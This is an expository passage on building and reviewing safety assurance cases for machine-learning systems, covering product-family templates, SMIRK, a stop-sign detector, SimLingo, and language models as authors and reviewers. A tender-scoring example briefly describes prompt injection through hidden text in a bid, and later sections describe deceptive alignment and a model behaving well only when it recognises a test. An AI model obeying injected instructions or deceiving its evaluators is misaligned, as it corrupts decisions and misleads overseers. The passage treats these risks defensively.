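One of their templates is enumeration. To show that something holds for every item in a finite list, the template creates one sub-goal for each item. The lifted version takes a list in which each item has a presence condition, and gives the resulting goal the same condition. Let I be the original template, I↑ its lifted version, x the data for the family, and |c the operation of selecting the part that belongs to configuration c. The lift is correct if, for every valid configuration,

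I↑(x)|c = I(x|c)

On the left, the software builds the family's goals and then selects those for one product. On the right, it selects the product's data and then builds the goals. For the car with only the night feature, the software creates four goals and keeps two on the left. On the right, it selects two conditions and creates a goal for each, which gives the same two goals.

Murphy and colleagues prove that a correctly lifted template is sound if the original is, as long as the template's conditions hold for every product. They checked the theory behind PLACIDUS in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The condition for enumeration is that the list matches the set in the parent goal. A program can check this for the alarm states in a software model, but for the kinds of weather on British roads, someone must first define the complete set.

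PLACIDUS has four stages, in which engineers decide which arguments and analyses the project may use, formalise them, lift them to the family, and then build the argument. The analyses need lifting as well as the templates. For example, model checking examines every possible run of a system model for violations of a property, and a lifted model checker does this for all the products together. The argument then needs an extra goal stating that the lifted tool does so correctly. Engineers can reuse the evidence for that goal whenever they use the tool.

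The researchers tried the method on a family of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. The 2024 version had six optional features and 36 valid configurations. The top claim was that a pump gives no dose while an alarm is active. A lifted query found the alarm states and the pumps that had them, and the software turned each state into a goal with the right presence condition. The model checker then verified the claim about dose-rate alarms for every pump that monitors its infusion rate.

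The 2025 paper starts with a family of 20 pump configurations, then adds two features that bring the total to 25. Users can now program the infusion on some pumps, and pumps with a display also show past infusions. The software labels each part of the old argument "reuse", "revise" or, if it cannot determine which of those applies, "recheck". It first works down the argument, checking whether each step of reasoning still holds. It then works up from the evidence and gives each goal the worst label among its supports, with "revise" ranked worst and "reuse" best.

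Existing pumps without a display kept all their assurance. For those with a display, the model-checking results needed to be reviewed again. The programmable pumps had a new alarm that no goal covered, so their part of the argument needed revision. With such a result, a manufacturer could release an update for the unaffected products while engineers worked on the others.

In both studies, the researchers demonstrate their method on part of an assurance case that they designed for that purpose, and they call for trials with engineers in industry. Their tool also relies on people to verify the templates beforehand. For machine learning, the saving would depend on how much the products share. Cars that use the same trained network could share its spectral norm report. Two networks trained separately for day and night have different weights, so engineers would probably still have to analyse each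 one.

### Choosing from a configuration menu

Presence conditions could also control the choices in a general argument. Confiance.ai's robustness argument has 36 variants if its three criteria, two norms and six methods are independent. An engineer could treat each option as a feature and write a feature model that requires exactly one criterion, one norm and one method. A menu would show the three lists and disable any option that conflicts with an earlier selection. If the available Lipschitz design gives a useful guarantee only for the Euclidean norm, the engineer could add the rule "Lipschitz implies Euclidean", which removes three variants, one for each criterion, and leaves 33. After the last selection, the software would delete the unused branches.

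The menu would prevent contradictory selections but not irrelevant ones. "Night" describes the car, so a reviewer can check it against the car's specification. "Euclidean" is a choice about how to argue, suitable only if that norm measures the disturbance named in the claim. The menu would let a team select the Euclidean norm and a Lipschitz design for a claim about dense fog. An engineer could add a rule to forbid this, but only after recognising the problem.

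The menu also needs a way to record uncertainty. If nobody knows whether the car will drive in snow, leaving the box unticked would remove the snow goals, as if someone had decided to exclude snow. A third setting, "not decided", could keep the goals and mark them as undeveloped.

### Language models

Methods that use design models do not help a team whose information is spread across ordinary documents. Odu and colleagues therefore asked whether large language models could instantiate patterns for any system, regardless of how its engineers had designed it.

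They first converted each pattern into predicates, short logical statements that record its elements, placeholders and connections. They then used two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to generate assurance cases. Some prompts gave the models no specialist knowledge, while others added combinations of field information, system information, the predicate rules and worked examples. Odu (2024), a master's thesis also called *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, describes the experiments in more detail.

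The experiments covered five systems, including an aircraft collision-avoidance system, an underwater robot and an infusion pump. For each, the researchers had a pattern and an existing assurance case to compare with the model's version. They measured exact matches, similarity of meaning and BLEU, a score from machine translation research for overlapping words and phrases. People also rated how reasonable some of the generated cases were.

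The models could produce assurance cases that followed the patterns but sometimes made mistakes in relationships specific to a pattern. Odu and colleagues concluded that the models fell short of human experts and recommended a semi-automatic approach. Both models are now more than two years old and well behind current ones, so a team should not decide whether to use a language model today based on this 2024 finding alone.

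The thesis also covers a machine-learning component, the part of Baidu's Apollo driving system that predicts where other road users will go. Odu built a safety case for it by hand from AMLAS patterns and then had a language model generate one. The combined pattern drew on the AMLAS stages for scoping, requirements and deployment but left out those for data, learning and verification, where many of the difficulties specific to machine learning arise.

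Text similarity is a weak measure of whether an argument is right. Suppose the reference goal is "The classifier keeps its label under disturbances up to 0.11" and a model writes 0.22 instead. Nine of the ten words match, but the new claim covers disturbances twice as large and may be false. A correct paraphrase could score much lower because it uses different words.

A better test would score filling and judging separately. For filling, an examiner could count wrong values, missing repetitions and references to the wrong version of a document. For judging, the examiner could give the model descriptions of two cars that differ in one relevant fact, such as whether they drive in snow, and check whether it keeps the right branches for each. Some descriptions should omit that fact, and the model should then leave the choice open. A model that always produced a complete argument would fail these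 cases.

Teams can also combine a language model with the formal method. The model would draft the data table from the documents, with a quotation from them beside each value. A program like Denney and Pai's would then check the table and build the argument, which would prevent the structural errors that Odu and colleagues found. An engineer could check most of the values against the quotations and spend the remaining time on the branches that the model marked for omission.

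## Published arguments and what fitting them required

Few organisations publish a complete argument for a machine-learning component together with its evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents both for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. The code, data and test reports are public, so anyone can compare the claims with the results.

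### SMIRK: braking for pedestrians

SMIRK assists a human driver. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, SMIRK brakes at full power. SMIRK is designed only for rural roads in clear daylight, at speeds of at most 70 kilometres an hour, with no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian, who must be upright.

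SMIRK's single safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but has almost no way to counteract a sudden unnecessary stop.

The argument follows AMLAS, York's six-stage method, with some changes to its patterns. Borg and colleagues added a goal that the component rejects input unlike its training data. To support it they built a "safety cage", whose main part is a second network that compresses the picture of each detected object and then tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, so SMIRK does not brake. They also dropped the branch for formal verification. The justification element gives the reason, which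 is that formal methods are less mature than testing for a network this complex. (It has about 7.5 million parameters.)

SMIRK's response to a strange object is acceptable only because the system assists a driver, who can still brake if the safety cage rejects a real pedestrian. In a driverless car, the same response could kill someone, and the team would have to rewrite that part of the argument.

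Borg and colleagues took most of their numerical requirements from an earlier system that detected pedestrians at crossings, and the 93 per cent figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked the four-second trigger against braking distances. For the 93 per cent figure, they cite a feasibility study and later system tests. A feasibility study can show that the network reaches 93 per cent, but the argument also needs evidence that this is enough for this car on these roads.

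Engineers who had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The table gives the main results with and without the safety cage.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
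| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 metres | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone fails the requirement on false positives, and adding the cage brings it well within the limit. But the cage also rejects real pedestrians, and the component with the cage fails the requirement on repeated misses. The specification allows at most 1 per cent of five-frame sequences to have more than one miss. Borg and colleagues report a pass because their results tables use a limit of 3 per cent. Five frames take half a second, in which a car at 70 kilometres an hour covers about 10 metres, so the looser limit may well be tolerable. The argument would then need to state the 3 per cent limit in the requirement and justify it in terms of braking.

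Another problem is that the cage caused more misses for some groups of pedestrians than for others. It added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these were of male pedestrians. The verification images contain only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. The road worker therefore accounts for nearly all the added misses. The full component missed him in 3.8 per cent of images, against 0.13 per cent for the woman. The training images show two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the cage probably classified him as not a person because of his work clothes.

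The percentage understates the problem, because SMIRK keeps treating an object as anomalous once the cage has rejected it, so one wrong rejection could prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. In the system tests, the road worker appeared in four of the basic scenarios and the car braked each time, so the problem may be confined to certain positions or angles. AMLAS requires a log of erroneous behaviour, and SMIRK's log covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the cage's poor performance at close range. It does not mention the road worker, although one requirement is to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

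For the system tests, Borg and colleagues reduced 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position and speed to 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian who started 20 metres away ran towards the car, which hit them at 16 metres a second, almost its full speed. This still counts as a pass because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent, so the claim "SMIRK is safe" does not mean that nobody gets hit. In 13 further scenarios with cones, cubes and similar objects, SMIRK never braked.

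Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not systematically analysed how the argument would carry over to one. They expect the parts about data and deployment to change most. The images come from a simulator, where nothing appears unless somebody puts it there, so they contain very few objects that a detector might mistake for a person. All the pedestrians also have the same radar signature.

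The tests count a detection as a false positive when the predicted box overlaps the true one too little, even if a pedestrian is there and braking would be right. Most of the false positives that remained with the cage were detections of distant children that failed this overlap test, so the score overstates the risk of ghost braking.

The industrial partners were so wary of legal liability that the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the validity of their work. An assessor would need such a record to check whether the verifiers were independent.

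### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

BSI, the British standards body, has published a shorter example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It fits the stop-sign detector from the AMLAS worked example to the road-vehicle standard on AI. Hawkins helped write AMLAS, and both examples have the same safety requirements, including a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. The new material is mostly about the data and what the standard requires.

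The dataset has about 52,000 pictures of signs in 43 classes, taken in Germany for a British car. The car's camera differs from the one that took them, but Hawkins considers it close enough because its performance is comparable and its resolution is identical. The team used only some of the many pictures of speed-limit signs to keep the classes balanced.

One data requirement called for an equal number of samples of every sign in the British regulations. The team had too few pictures of some wildlife warnings, so it merged these into one class. A detector trained this way cannot tell one animal warning from another. This hardly affects a claim about stop signs, but it could matter for a car that slows down more for deer than for ducks. Merging the signs also broke the requirement as written, which applied to each sign separately. As with SMIRK's limit on repeated misses, the team should have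 changed the requirement openly and explained why the weaker version was enough.

Comparing the example with the standard's own requirements shows how much of the fitting remains.

| ISO/PAS 8800 requires | The use case provides |
|---|---|
| A justification that the requirements on the model achieve those on the system | An outline of the calculation needed, without the calculation |
| Data requirements that trace to the safety requirements | Five examples, with how the team checked each |
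| A report to the vehicle's developers on conditions where the component falls short | A fog level beyond which the score drops below 0.90, but no report |
| An evaluation of differences between the development computer and the one in the car | No example |
| Validation in the complete vehicle | No example |

Hawkins says at the start that the example does not address every requirement, and describes it as a single pass through a process that would normally repeat many times. The example also leaves hardware failures to other parts of the vehicle's safety work.

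Hawkins reports the fog limit of 0.5 as a result for the selected model, whereas Paterson and colleagues gave it only as an illustration. The detector is meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but Hawkins gives no figure for the driver's performance and does not say how a fog level of 0.5 relates to the "low", "medium" and "high" fog in the robustness requirement. Without this information, even an accurate plot cannot support the claim.

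### SimLingo: accepting and rejecting instructions

SMIRK and the stop-sign detector each feed one kind of information to ordinary software that decides what the car does. SimLingo is a research system that drives with a vision-language-action model, so a passenger can instruct it, for example, to overtake just before a bend. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* therefore needed claims that AMLAS does not provide.

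The method starts with hazard analysis. Engineers list what the system should do, such as reach its destination or reject dangerous instructions, and consider how each function could fail in nine driving situations, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing. Unlike ordinary hazard analysis, this version also includes "safe events", which record what should happen when the system obeys a harmless instruction.

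The results lead to two patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. The argument needs both, because a car that ignored every instruction would satisfy the first pattern. An instruction such as "overtake now" may be safe on a clear straight road but lethal at a junction, so the engineers divide each goal by situation.

Fitting the patterns to SimLingo required filling in its name, the functions and the driving situations. The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Context elements at the top record that it drives in the CARLA simulator, uses a camera as its sensor, and shares the road with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.

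The paper sets no numerical requirements for any of this. A testable requirement might read: "At intersections, SimLingo rejects at least 99 per cent of the dangerous instructions in the test set and accepts at least 95 per cent of the safe ones" (the figures are invented). The team would then need a set of labelled instructions and a rule for labelling cases where careful drivers disagree.

The reason for accepting safe instructions also reflects the use of a simulator. The researchers want the car to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points, which are part of CARLA's scoring of driving systems. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a safety case for a real car would need a different reason, such as that ignoring "stop, I feel ill" could harm the passenger.

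In the published step-by-step procedure, engineers instantiate every pattern in the library and then look for a suitable solution for each of the lowest goals. The procedure has no step for leaving out a pattern that does not fit the purpose, or for marking a goal as undeveloped when no evidence exists. The missing selection step does no harm while the library has only two patterns and both apply, but engineers will need a rule for choosing patterns when the library is larger. The researchers plan to add patterns for ambiguous and hostile instructions, conflicting perceptions and ethical decisions, and to try the method on other driving systems.

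### Lessons from other uses of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues report that the early stages were the hardest in healthcare. The sepsis system recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Patients and their treatment vary so much that the team found it hard to say what the component was responsible for and which recommendations were unsafe. Once the clinicians helped settle both questions, the team could turn the hazard into requirements, including constraints on how the model learned.

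A system that detects wildfires from satellite images was easier to scope. Its argument centres on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, and the team traced how both are controlled through all six stages. SMIRK can make the same two kinds of error, and so can SimLingo in handling its instructions. How to balance them depends on the purpose, because a false fire alarm may waste a helicopter flight, while a false pedestrian alarm may cause a crash.

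Paterson and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, and that developers of machine learning often concentrate on the technology instead. In healthcare, people rarely define where one system or service ends and the next begins, so even a careful team may not know which hazards it is responsible for. AMLAS does not solve this problem, and Paterson and colleagues advise combining it with guidance on the wider system, such as ISO 21448 for road vehicles.

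The evidence for AMLAS consists mainly of such applications. Most use supervised learning, and several involved researchers who helped write AMLAS. They show that teams can carry out the method, but nobody has yet compared the resulting arguments with those of teams that worked without it. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating how effective the method is.

### Models without a single purpose

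A large language model may draft letters in one company and write software in another, so no single description of its role, its conditions of use and the property to be shown can cover every use. But the model can be part of many systems that each have a clear purpose.

Researchers at York therefore base their safety arguments on the system that contains the model. Paterson and colleagues hold that a safety claim makes sense only in relation to the system, the component's role in it, the environment and the hazards. Ibrahim Habli and colleagues extend this to general-purpose models in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), where BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". They want one argument for the whole system, whether it contains a narrow classifier or a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). The argument must also address new kinds of hazardous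 behaviour that arise from the model's advanced capabilities.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers parts for building such arguments. It classifies claims as assertions, constraints or statements about capability, and also classifies types of reasoning and evidence. Engineers may combine the types freely. The paper's case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders (companies' bids for public contracts).

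A simplified version, with invented details, shows how limiting a general-purpose model to one purpose makes it possible to assess. Suppose the model reads each bid and proposes a score out of ten. It has no access to email, payments or the internet, and a panel of officials makes the decision. The team does not have to show that the model writes safe software or gives sound medical advice, because this system never uses it for either.

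The team has to show that the scores are good enough. It has no correct scores to compare them with, so it uses agreement between panels as a baseline. On 1,000 past bids that two panels scored independently, the panels were within one point of each other 93 per cent of the time. The team then claims that the model agrees with a panel at least as often as another panel does. This comparison is fair, but it can't reveal faults that the model shares with the panels. If officials have always overrated long bids, a model that also overrates them will still agree with the panels.

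The model's generality still creates hazards within this narrow use. A company could hide an instruction in its bid to award full marks, and a language model might follow it, unlike a program that only counts keywords. The team can test the model on bids containing such instructions, strip hidden text from bids before the model scores them, and ask the panel to read every bid that scores nine or ten.

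Keeping the argument valid is harder than it was for the stop-sign detector, whose developers could freeze the weights. *A Structured Approach* points out that the supplier of a proprietary model may change it without the system owner's control or knowledge. The context element should therefore name a fixed version, and the contract should guarantee access to it. If the supplier refuses, the team could rescore the 1,000 bids every Monday, but a change on Tuesday might then affect decisions until the next Monday.

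### Hazards that remain in every use

An argument about tenders cannot show that the model is safe when anyone else uses it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon has that ability in any system, even if the tender system never triggers it. The government department controls its own system but not the model's other customers, or thieves who might copy the weights.

The model's developer is responsible for making arguments about hazards of this kind, and researchers have sketched several. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise these sketches for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the risk at each stage of its design, and that tests are only one part of the case. They want the argument for a frontier model to begin before training and continue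 until the developer withdraws the model.

They also object to some uses of the notation. In one published argument, for example, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test results, with no reasoning to show why those results are supposed to be enough.

Their own GSN example has the top goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events: the model having capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Each event has goals for development, deployment and the period after release. For the weapons hazard, they describe how a developer might work through the risk. Dangerous knowledge enters with the training data, and there is too much data to remove all of that knowledge.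 The developer therefore trains the model with human feedback, adds further safeguards because this training is imperfect, and records who accepts the remaining risk.

This example is still a general argument. It names no particular model, and its solutions refer to published research rather than to results for one system. A developer who used it would have to replace each solution with evidence from their own system, and would probably find some of that evidence missing.

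The criticism of release-only arguments is sound where earlier decisions affect the hazard. For example, a record of which biology papers the developer removed before training can support a claim that tests alone would leave uncertain. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because engineers can calculate how a thicker blade changes the chance that an engine fails, and no comparable method connects a choice in training to the absence of deception. Recording the whole development process gives an assessor more to examine, though much of it will be weaker evidence than an aircraft designer could offer.

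The table shows how far an argument for the tender system alone could deal with different hazards.

| Hazard | Can the argument for the tender system cover it? |
|---|---|
| The model misjudges a bid | Yes, with tests on past bids and review by the panel |
| A bidder manipulates the model through the text | Largely, with tests, filtering and checks on high scores |
| The model takes harmful actions outside its task | Largely, if the system gives it no means of acting |
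| The supplier changes the model | Only if the team can fix the version or detect the change |
| Someone else uses the model to help make a weapon | No, because the team does not control other users |
| The model behaves well only when it recognises a test | Only in part, because the team's own tests may be misleading |

Deceptive behaviour belongs on both sides of the division, because it is a property of the model and also undermines the evidence for each use. If the model could tell the 1,000 past bids from live ones, its good agreement with the panels would be weak evidence of how it scores live bids. The department can limit the damage by checking a random sample of live scores and keeping the decision with the panel. Those protections are much weaker when the model acts by itself for hours, so the argument for such a use has to rely more on the developer's claims about the model.

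Separate arguments can also miss a risk that adds up across uses. Suppose 10,000 organisations each have a good argument that leaves a chance of 1 in 100,000 of a catastrophe in a year. If the systems fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Each organisation could reasonably accept its own share, but few people would accept the total. Systems that use the same model are also unlikely to fail independently. A shared flaw could lower the chance that anything goes wrong in a given year but cause hundreds of failures at once when it does. Only the developer, or a regulator with information about all the uses, can argue about that total.

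For a general-purpose model, the department needs its own argument about tenders and the developer's argument about the model. The two have to be consistent. If the developer's argument assumes that every customer filters harmful requests, the department has to include such a filter in the tender system or show why the system does not need one. Both arguments must also cover the same version of the model.

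## Checking the finished argument

A regulator, a customer or an internal safety board eventually has to accept or reject the argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends reviewing the argument throughout a project, since a poor strategy is easier to replace before the team has collected evidence for it. Authorities seldom promise in advance to accept a conclusion. A team can usually get, at most, what the Club calls a "non-negative" response, meaning that the reviewers have found no serious flaw so far.

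### The staged review

The GSN standard sets out a review in stages. The examples in the table are invented faults in the stop-sign argument.

| Stage | What the reviewer does | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Comprehension | Finds the claims, strategies, context and evidence | A strategy reads "All layers have a constant of at most 1", which is a claim |
| 2. Well-formedness | Looks for circular reasoning, unsupported claims and loose fragments | The rounding analysis is not connected to any goal |
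| 3. Expressive sufficiency | Asks for missing definitions and explanations | Nothing defines "defined environment" |
| 4. Criticism and defeat | Judges whether the premises are enough for the conclusion | The crops all come from summer |
| 5. Evidence audit | Opens the documents and compares them with the claims | The report counts 9,460 certificates, but the goal says 9,560 |

Later stages take more expertise and depend on the earlier ones, so a reviewer who finds a serious problem should usually stop and send the argument back. An argument may look weak at stage 4 only because nobody explained it properly at stage 3. Software can do some of stage 2, but stage 4 needs someone who knows the system and its use.

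For stage 4, the Club lists six things to consider: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. In the stop-sign argument, coverage is whether the evidence extends to every condition in the claim. Dependency matters because the certification report and the rounding analysis both use the same spectral norms, so one mistake in those norms could undermine both. A definition can be too narrow to be useful, as in the Club's example of a system that is safe on Tuesdays. A development log is only indirect evidence about the finished model, and a report on another model may not be relevant.

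Robustness here means how much the evidence could change before the argument failed. The stop-sign team has only 25 certificates to spare. But the certificates come from a cautious calculation, and the Club notes that passing narrowly on pessimistic assumptions can be more persuasive than passing comfortably on optimistic ones.

During the audit, the reviewer also asks who produced the evidence, whether competent people checked it, and whether the team had reason to trust its tools. Every mistake found in a report is a reason to doubt the rest of it. A high confidence score does not replace these checks. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any scoring technique gives trustworthy results in practice.

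### Common errors

A "leap of faith" is a step in an argument that is too large for a reader to follow. In the Club's example, the goal that a press is acceptably safe rests directly on the goal that a safety cage surrounds its drive machinery, so the reader cannot tell what the cage is for. The author should add a strategy about operating hazards and a goal that the press will not trap the operator's hands. The same error can occur just above the evidence, for instance when "The car stops at stop signs" rests directly on the classifier's certification report.

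Authors also put evidence in context elements. The Club gives the example of a goal about a system's failure rate with a fault tree attached as context. The fault tree is meant to support the claim, so it belongs in a solution. A reader who takes it for background may never ask whether the analysis is good enough. Similarly, "System has no common mode failures" should be an assumption, so that reviewers can see that the argument depends on it.

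Claims can also be hidden in strategies. A strategy worded "Interlocks used" states a fact about the design, but evidence that the interlocks exist or work can't be attached to a strategy. The author should write "Argument by appeal to the use of interlocks" and put the facts in goals beneath it.

Some errors are in the wording. A goal with several verbs probably contains several claims, and the evidence may support only one of them. Words such as "appropriate", "normal" and "timely" need definitions that someone can check. Even a plain word can be ambiguous. If a warning light must flash "momentarily", a British engineer expects a short flash, while an American may expect the light to flash soon.

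### Errors left over from fitting

An argument built by instantiating a general argument can pass all these checks and still contain mistakes made in the process. The notation has a symbol for only one of these mistakes, a placeholder that was never filled in.

| Error | How it appears in the diagram | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover placeholder | A small triangle under an element, or a name in curly brackets | Search for both, then look for vague phrases such as "the test data" that may have replaced a placeholder |
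| Choice resolved without a reason | One branch under a goal, with no justification element beside it | Compare the diagram with the general argument and ask about each missing branch |
| Evidence about another model version | The context says version 4.1, but the solution cites a report on 4.0 or gives no version | Open the report and check which weights the team tested |
| Conditions of use wider than the test data | The context includes night driving, but the sampling record lists only daytime | Compare the two lists of conditions line by line |

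An unexplained choice is the hardest to spot, because the solid diamond marking it disappears when the engineer resolves the choice, leaving no sign of an alternative in the finished diagram. The reviewer should also ask when the team made the choice, since the team may have kept only the branch that passed.

SCSC gives the use of old test evidence for new software as an example of a relevance problem. If the stop-sign team has only renamed the model file since the test report, it can show that the weights are identical and keep using the report. SCSC advises justifying any difference between the basis of the evidence and the context of the claim, and keeping evidence under configuration control so that nobody confuses one version with another.

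A short calculation can show how much depends on the missing conditions. Suppose 20 per cent of stop-sign crops in use come from night driving, but all 10,000 test crops come from daytime, and 95.6 per cent of them pass. For the overall share to reach 95 per cent, the share at night, x, must satisfy

0.8 × 95.6 + 0.2 × x ≥ 95

so x must be at least 92.6 per cent. The team has no evidence about x, so it has to collect night crops or narrow the claim.

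### Raising and answering a defeater

*Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Shahandashti, 2024) classifies defeaters, or specific reasons for doubt, by what they attack. A rebutting defeater casts doubt on a claim, an undermining defeater on the evidence, and an undercutting defeater on an inference. For example, learning that a car doing 80 miles an hour is on a private road undercuts the inference that its driver is breaking the speed limit, without casting doubt on the speed. The GSN standard uses "rebuttal" and "undercutting" in two inconsistent ways, and a correction is promised for its next version, so a reviewer should always say which element or arrow is in doubt.

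In GSN, a challenge is an ordinary goal or solution with a dashed, open-headed arrow pointing to its target. The target can be any element or any other arrow, including another challenge. A cross over an element or arrow marks it as defeated.

Suppose a reviewer of the stop-sign argument reads the maintenance log and learns that the team wiped the camera lenses every morning, which most owners will not do. The certification report is still correct, and the crops are still a random sample of the listed roads, weather, light and signs. But the reviewer now has reason to doubt the inference from those crops to the ones that ordinary cars will produce. The Club warns that it is easy to attack sound evidence when the fault is in the inference drawn from it.

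Several goals support that inference together, so the reviewer cannot challenge just one of their arrows. The standard requires a strategy that describes the whole step, such as "Argument from a random sample to all stop-sign crops", which the reviewer must add if it is missing. The reviewer then draws a goal, "The result does not hold for cars with dirty lenses", supports it with the maintenance log and runs a dashed arrow from it to the strategy. In the Club's example, a challenged element gets a cross immediately, but a team may instead treat the challenge as an open doubt until someone resolves it. That suits this case, because the log shows only that the test lenses were clean.

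To answer the challenge, the team films 2,000 more passes with lenses that nobody has cleaned for a month. The classifier earns a correct certificate on 1,925 crops, or 96.25 per cent, and the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is

0.9625 − 1.645 × √(0.9625 × 0.0375 / 2,000) ≈ 0.956

This is above the required 95 per cent. The team adds the new report as a solution, with a dashed arrow to the reviewer's goal, and puts a cross on that goal and on its challenge, so the strategy remains valid. If only 1,880 crops had passed, the observed share would have been 94 per cent, and the team would have put the cross on the strategy instead. It would then have had to improve the classifier or limit the claim to clean lenses.

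A defeated element doesn't always defeat the goal above it. In the Club's example, one goal rests on separate arguments about the product, the process and experience in the field. The goal still holds without the field evidence, though with weaker support. A goal that needs all its sub-goals would fail if it lost one. The notation can't determine whether a goal still holds, so the Club asks for an expert's judgement and a written reason.

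A determined reviewer could raise doubts indefinitely, for instance by asking about road salt on the lenses in winter. The Club accepts that a finished argument may still contain doubts that people have decided to live with. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each such doubt, or defeater, with the reason behind it, the assumptions it rests on and how serious it could be. It treats the reason as especially important when a team dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can then check the team's thinking. A team might, for example, dismiss the salt doubt because the car washes its lens every 50 miles.

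### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing hundreds of pages this way is slow, and Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested whether language models could help. They gave four models the text of four published GSN arguments, including one for an infusion pump and one for the prediction component of Baidu's Apollo. The models reviewed each argument against the first four stages of the standard's procedure. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each combination, this produced

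4 models × 4 arguments × 4 stages × 3 prompts × 5 runs = 960 reviews

One of the researchers scored every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table gives the averages over the three criteria.

| Model | Description of the stage only | With step-by-step instructions | With instructions and an example review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
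| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Instructions improved every model's reviews, and adding the example made little further difference. The average scores obscure a weakness in usefulness. With instructions and an example, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 1.2 for informativeness and 1.9 for coherence, but a worse 2.7 for usefulness. Its reviews were detailed, but an engineer could not always make much use of them. The models' criticisms often concerned documents that the argument cited but the researchers had not supplied.

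All four language models also overlooked some undeveloped goals and some repeated identifiers, which take no judgement to find. The infusion pump argument has two goals labelled G3, and only one lacks support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both did. GPT-4.1 found all five repeated identifiers in that argument on one run. An ordinary program that counts labels and looks for goals with nothing beneath them would find such faults every time, so a team should use one for stage 2 and keep the language model for questions of meaning.

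The models also rated the quality of the arguments, and they hardly agreed. Yu and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The twelve results ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine were negative. A model's overall grade is therefore a poor reason to accept or reject an argument, even if its individual comments are worth reading.

The study has no complete list of the faults in each argument, so it is unknown what share of them the models found. Planting known faults in sound arguments would let researchers measure this. All four models are far behind current ones, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a team could do today. A later paper, *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), concerns software that grades the defeaters a language model has written. An engineer still has to find out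 whether a well-written defeater is true. No model could have determined from the stop-sign diagram that the team wiped its lenses, because that fact was in a maintenance log.

### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

A careful review is worth the time and money only if assurance cases help. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft is the usual evidence that they may not. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's findings quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team produced it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, nevertheless called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

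Critics and defenders read this history differently. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says the inquiry found that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident, through a culture of "paper safety". A press report, *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, says the inquiry also saw the safety case as the best opportunity to discover the design flaws, and believed that a skilful one would have averted the fire risks. These findings are compatible, because a bad safety case can reassure people who would otherwise have kept looking, while a good one might have led them to the hot duct. The inquiry shows that the Nimrod safety case did reassure people in this way, but its view of what a good one would have done is an informed judgement that nobody can test.

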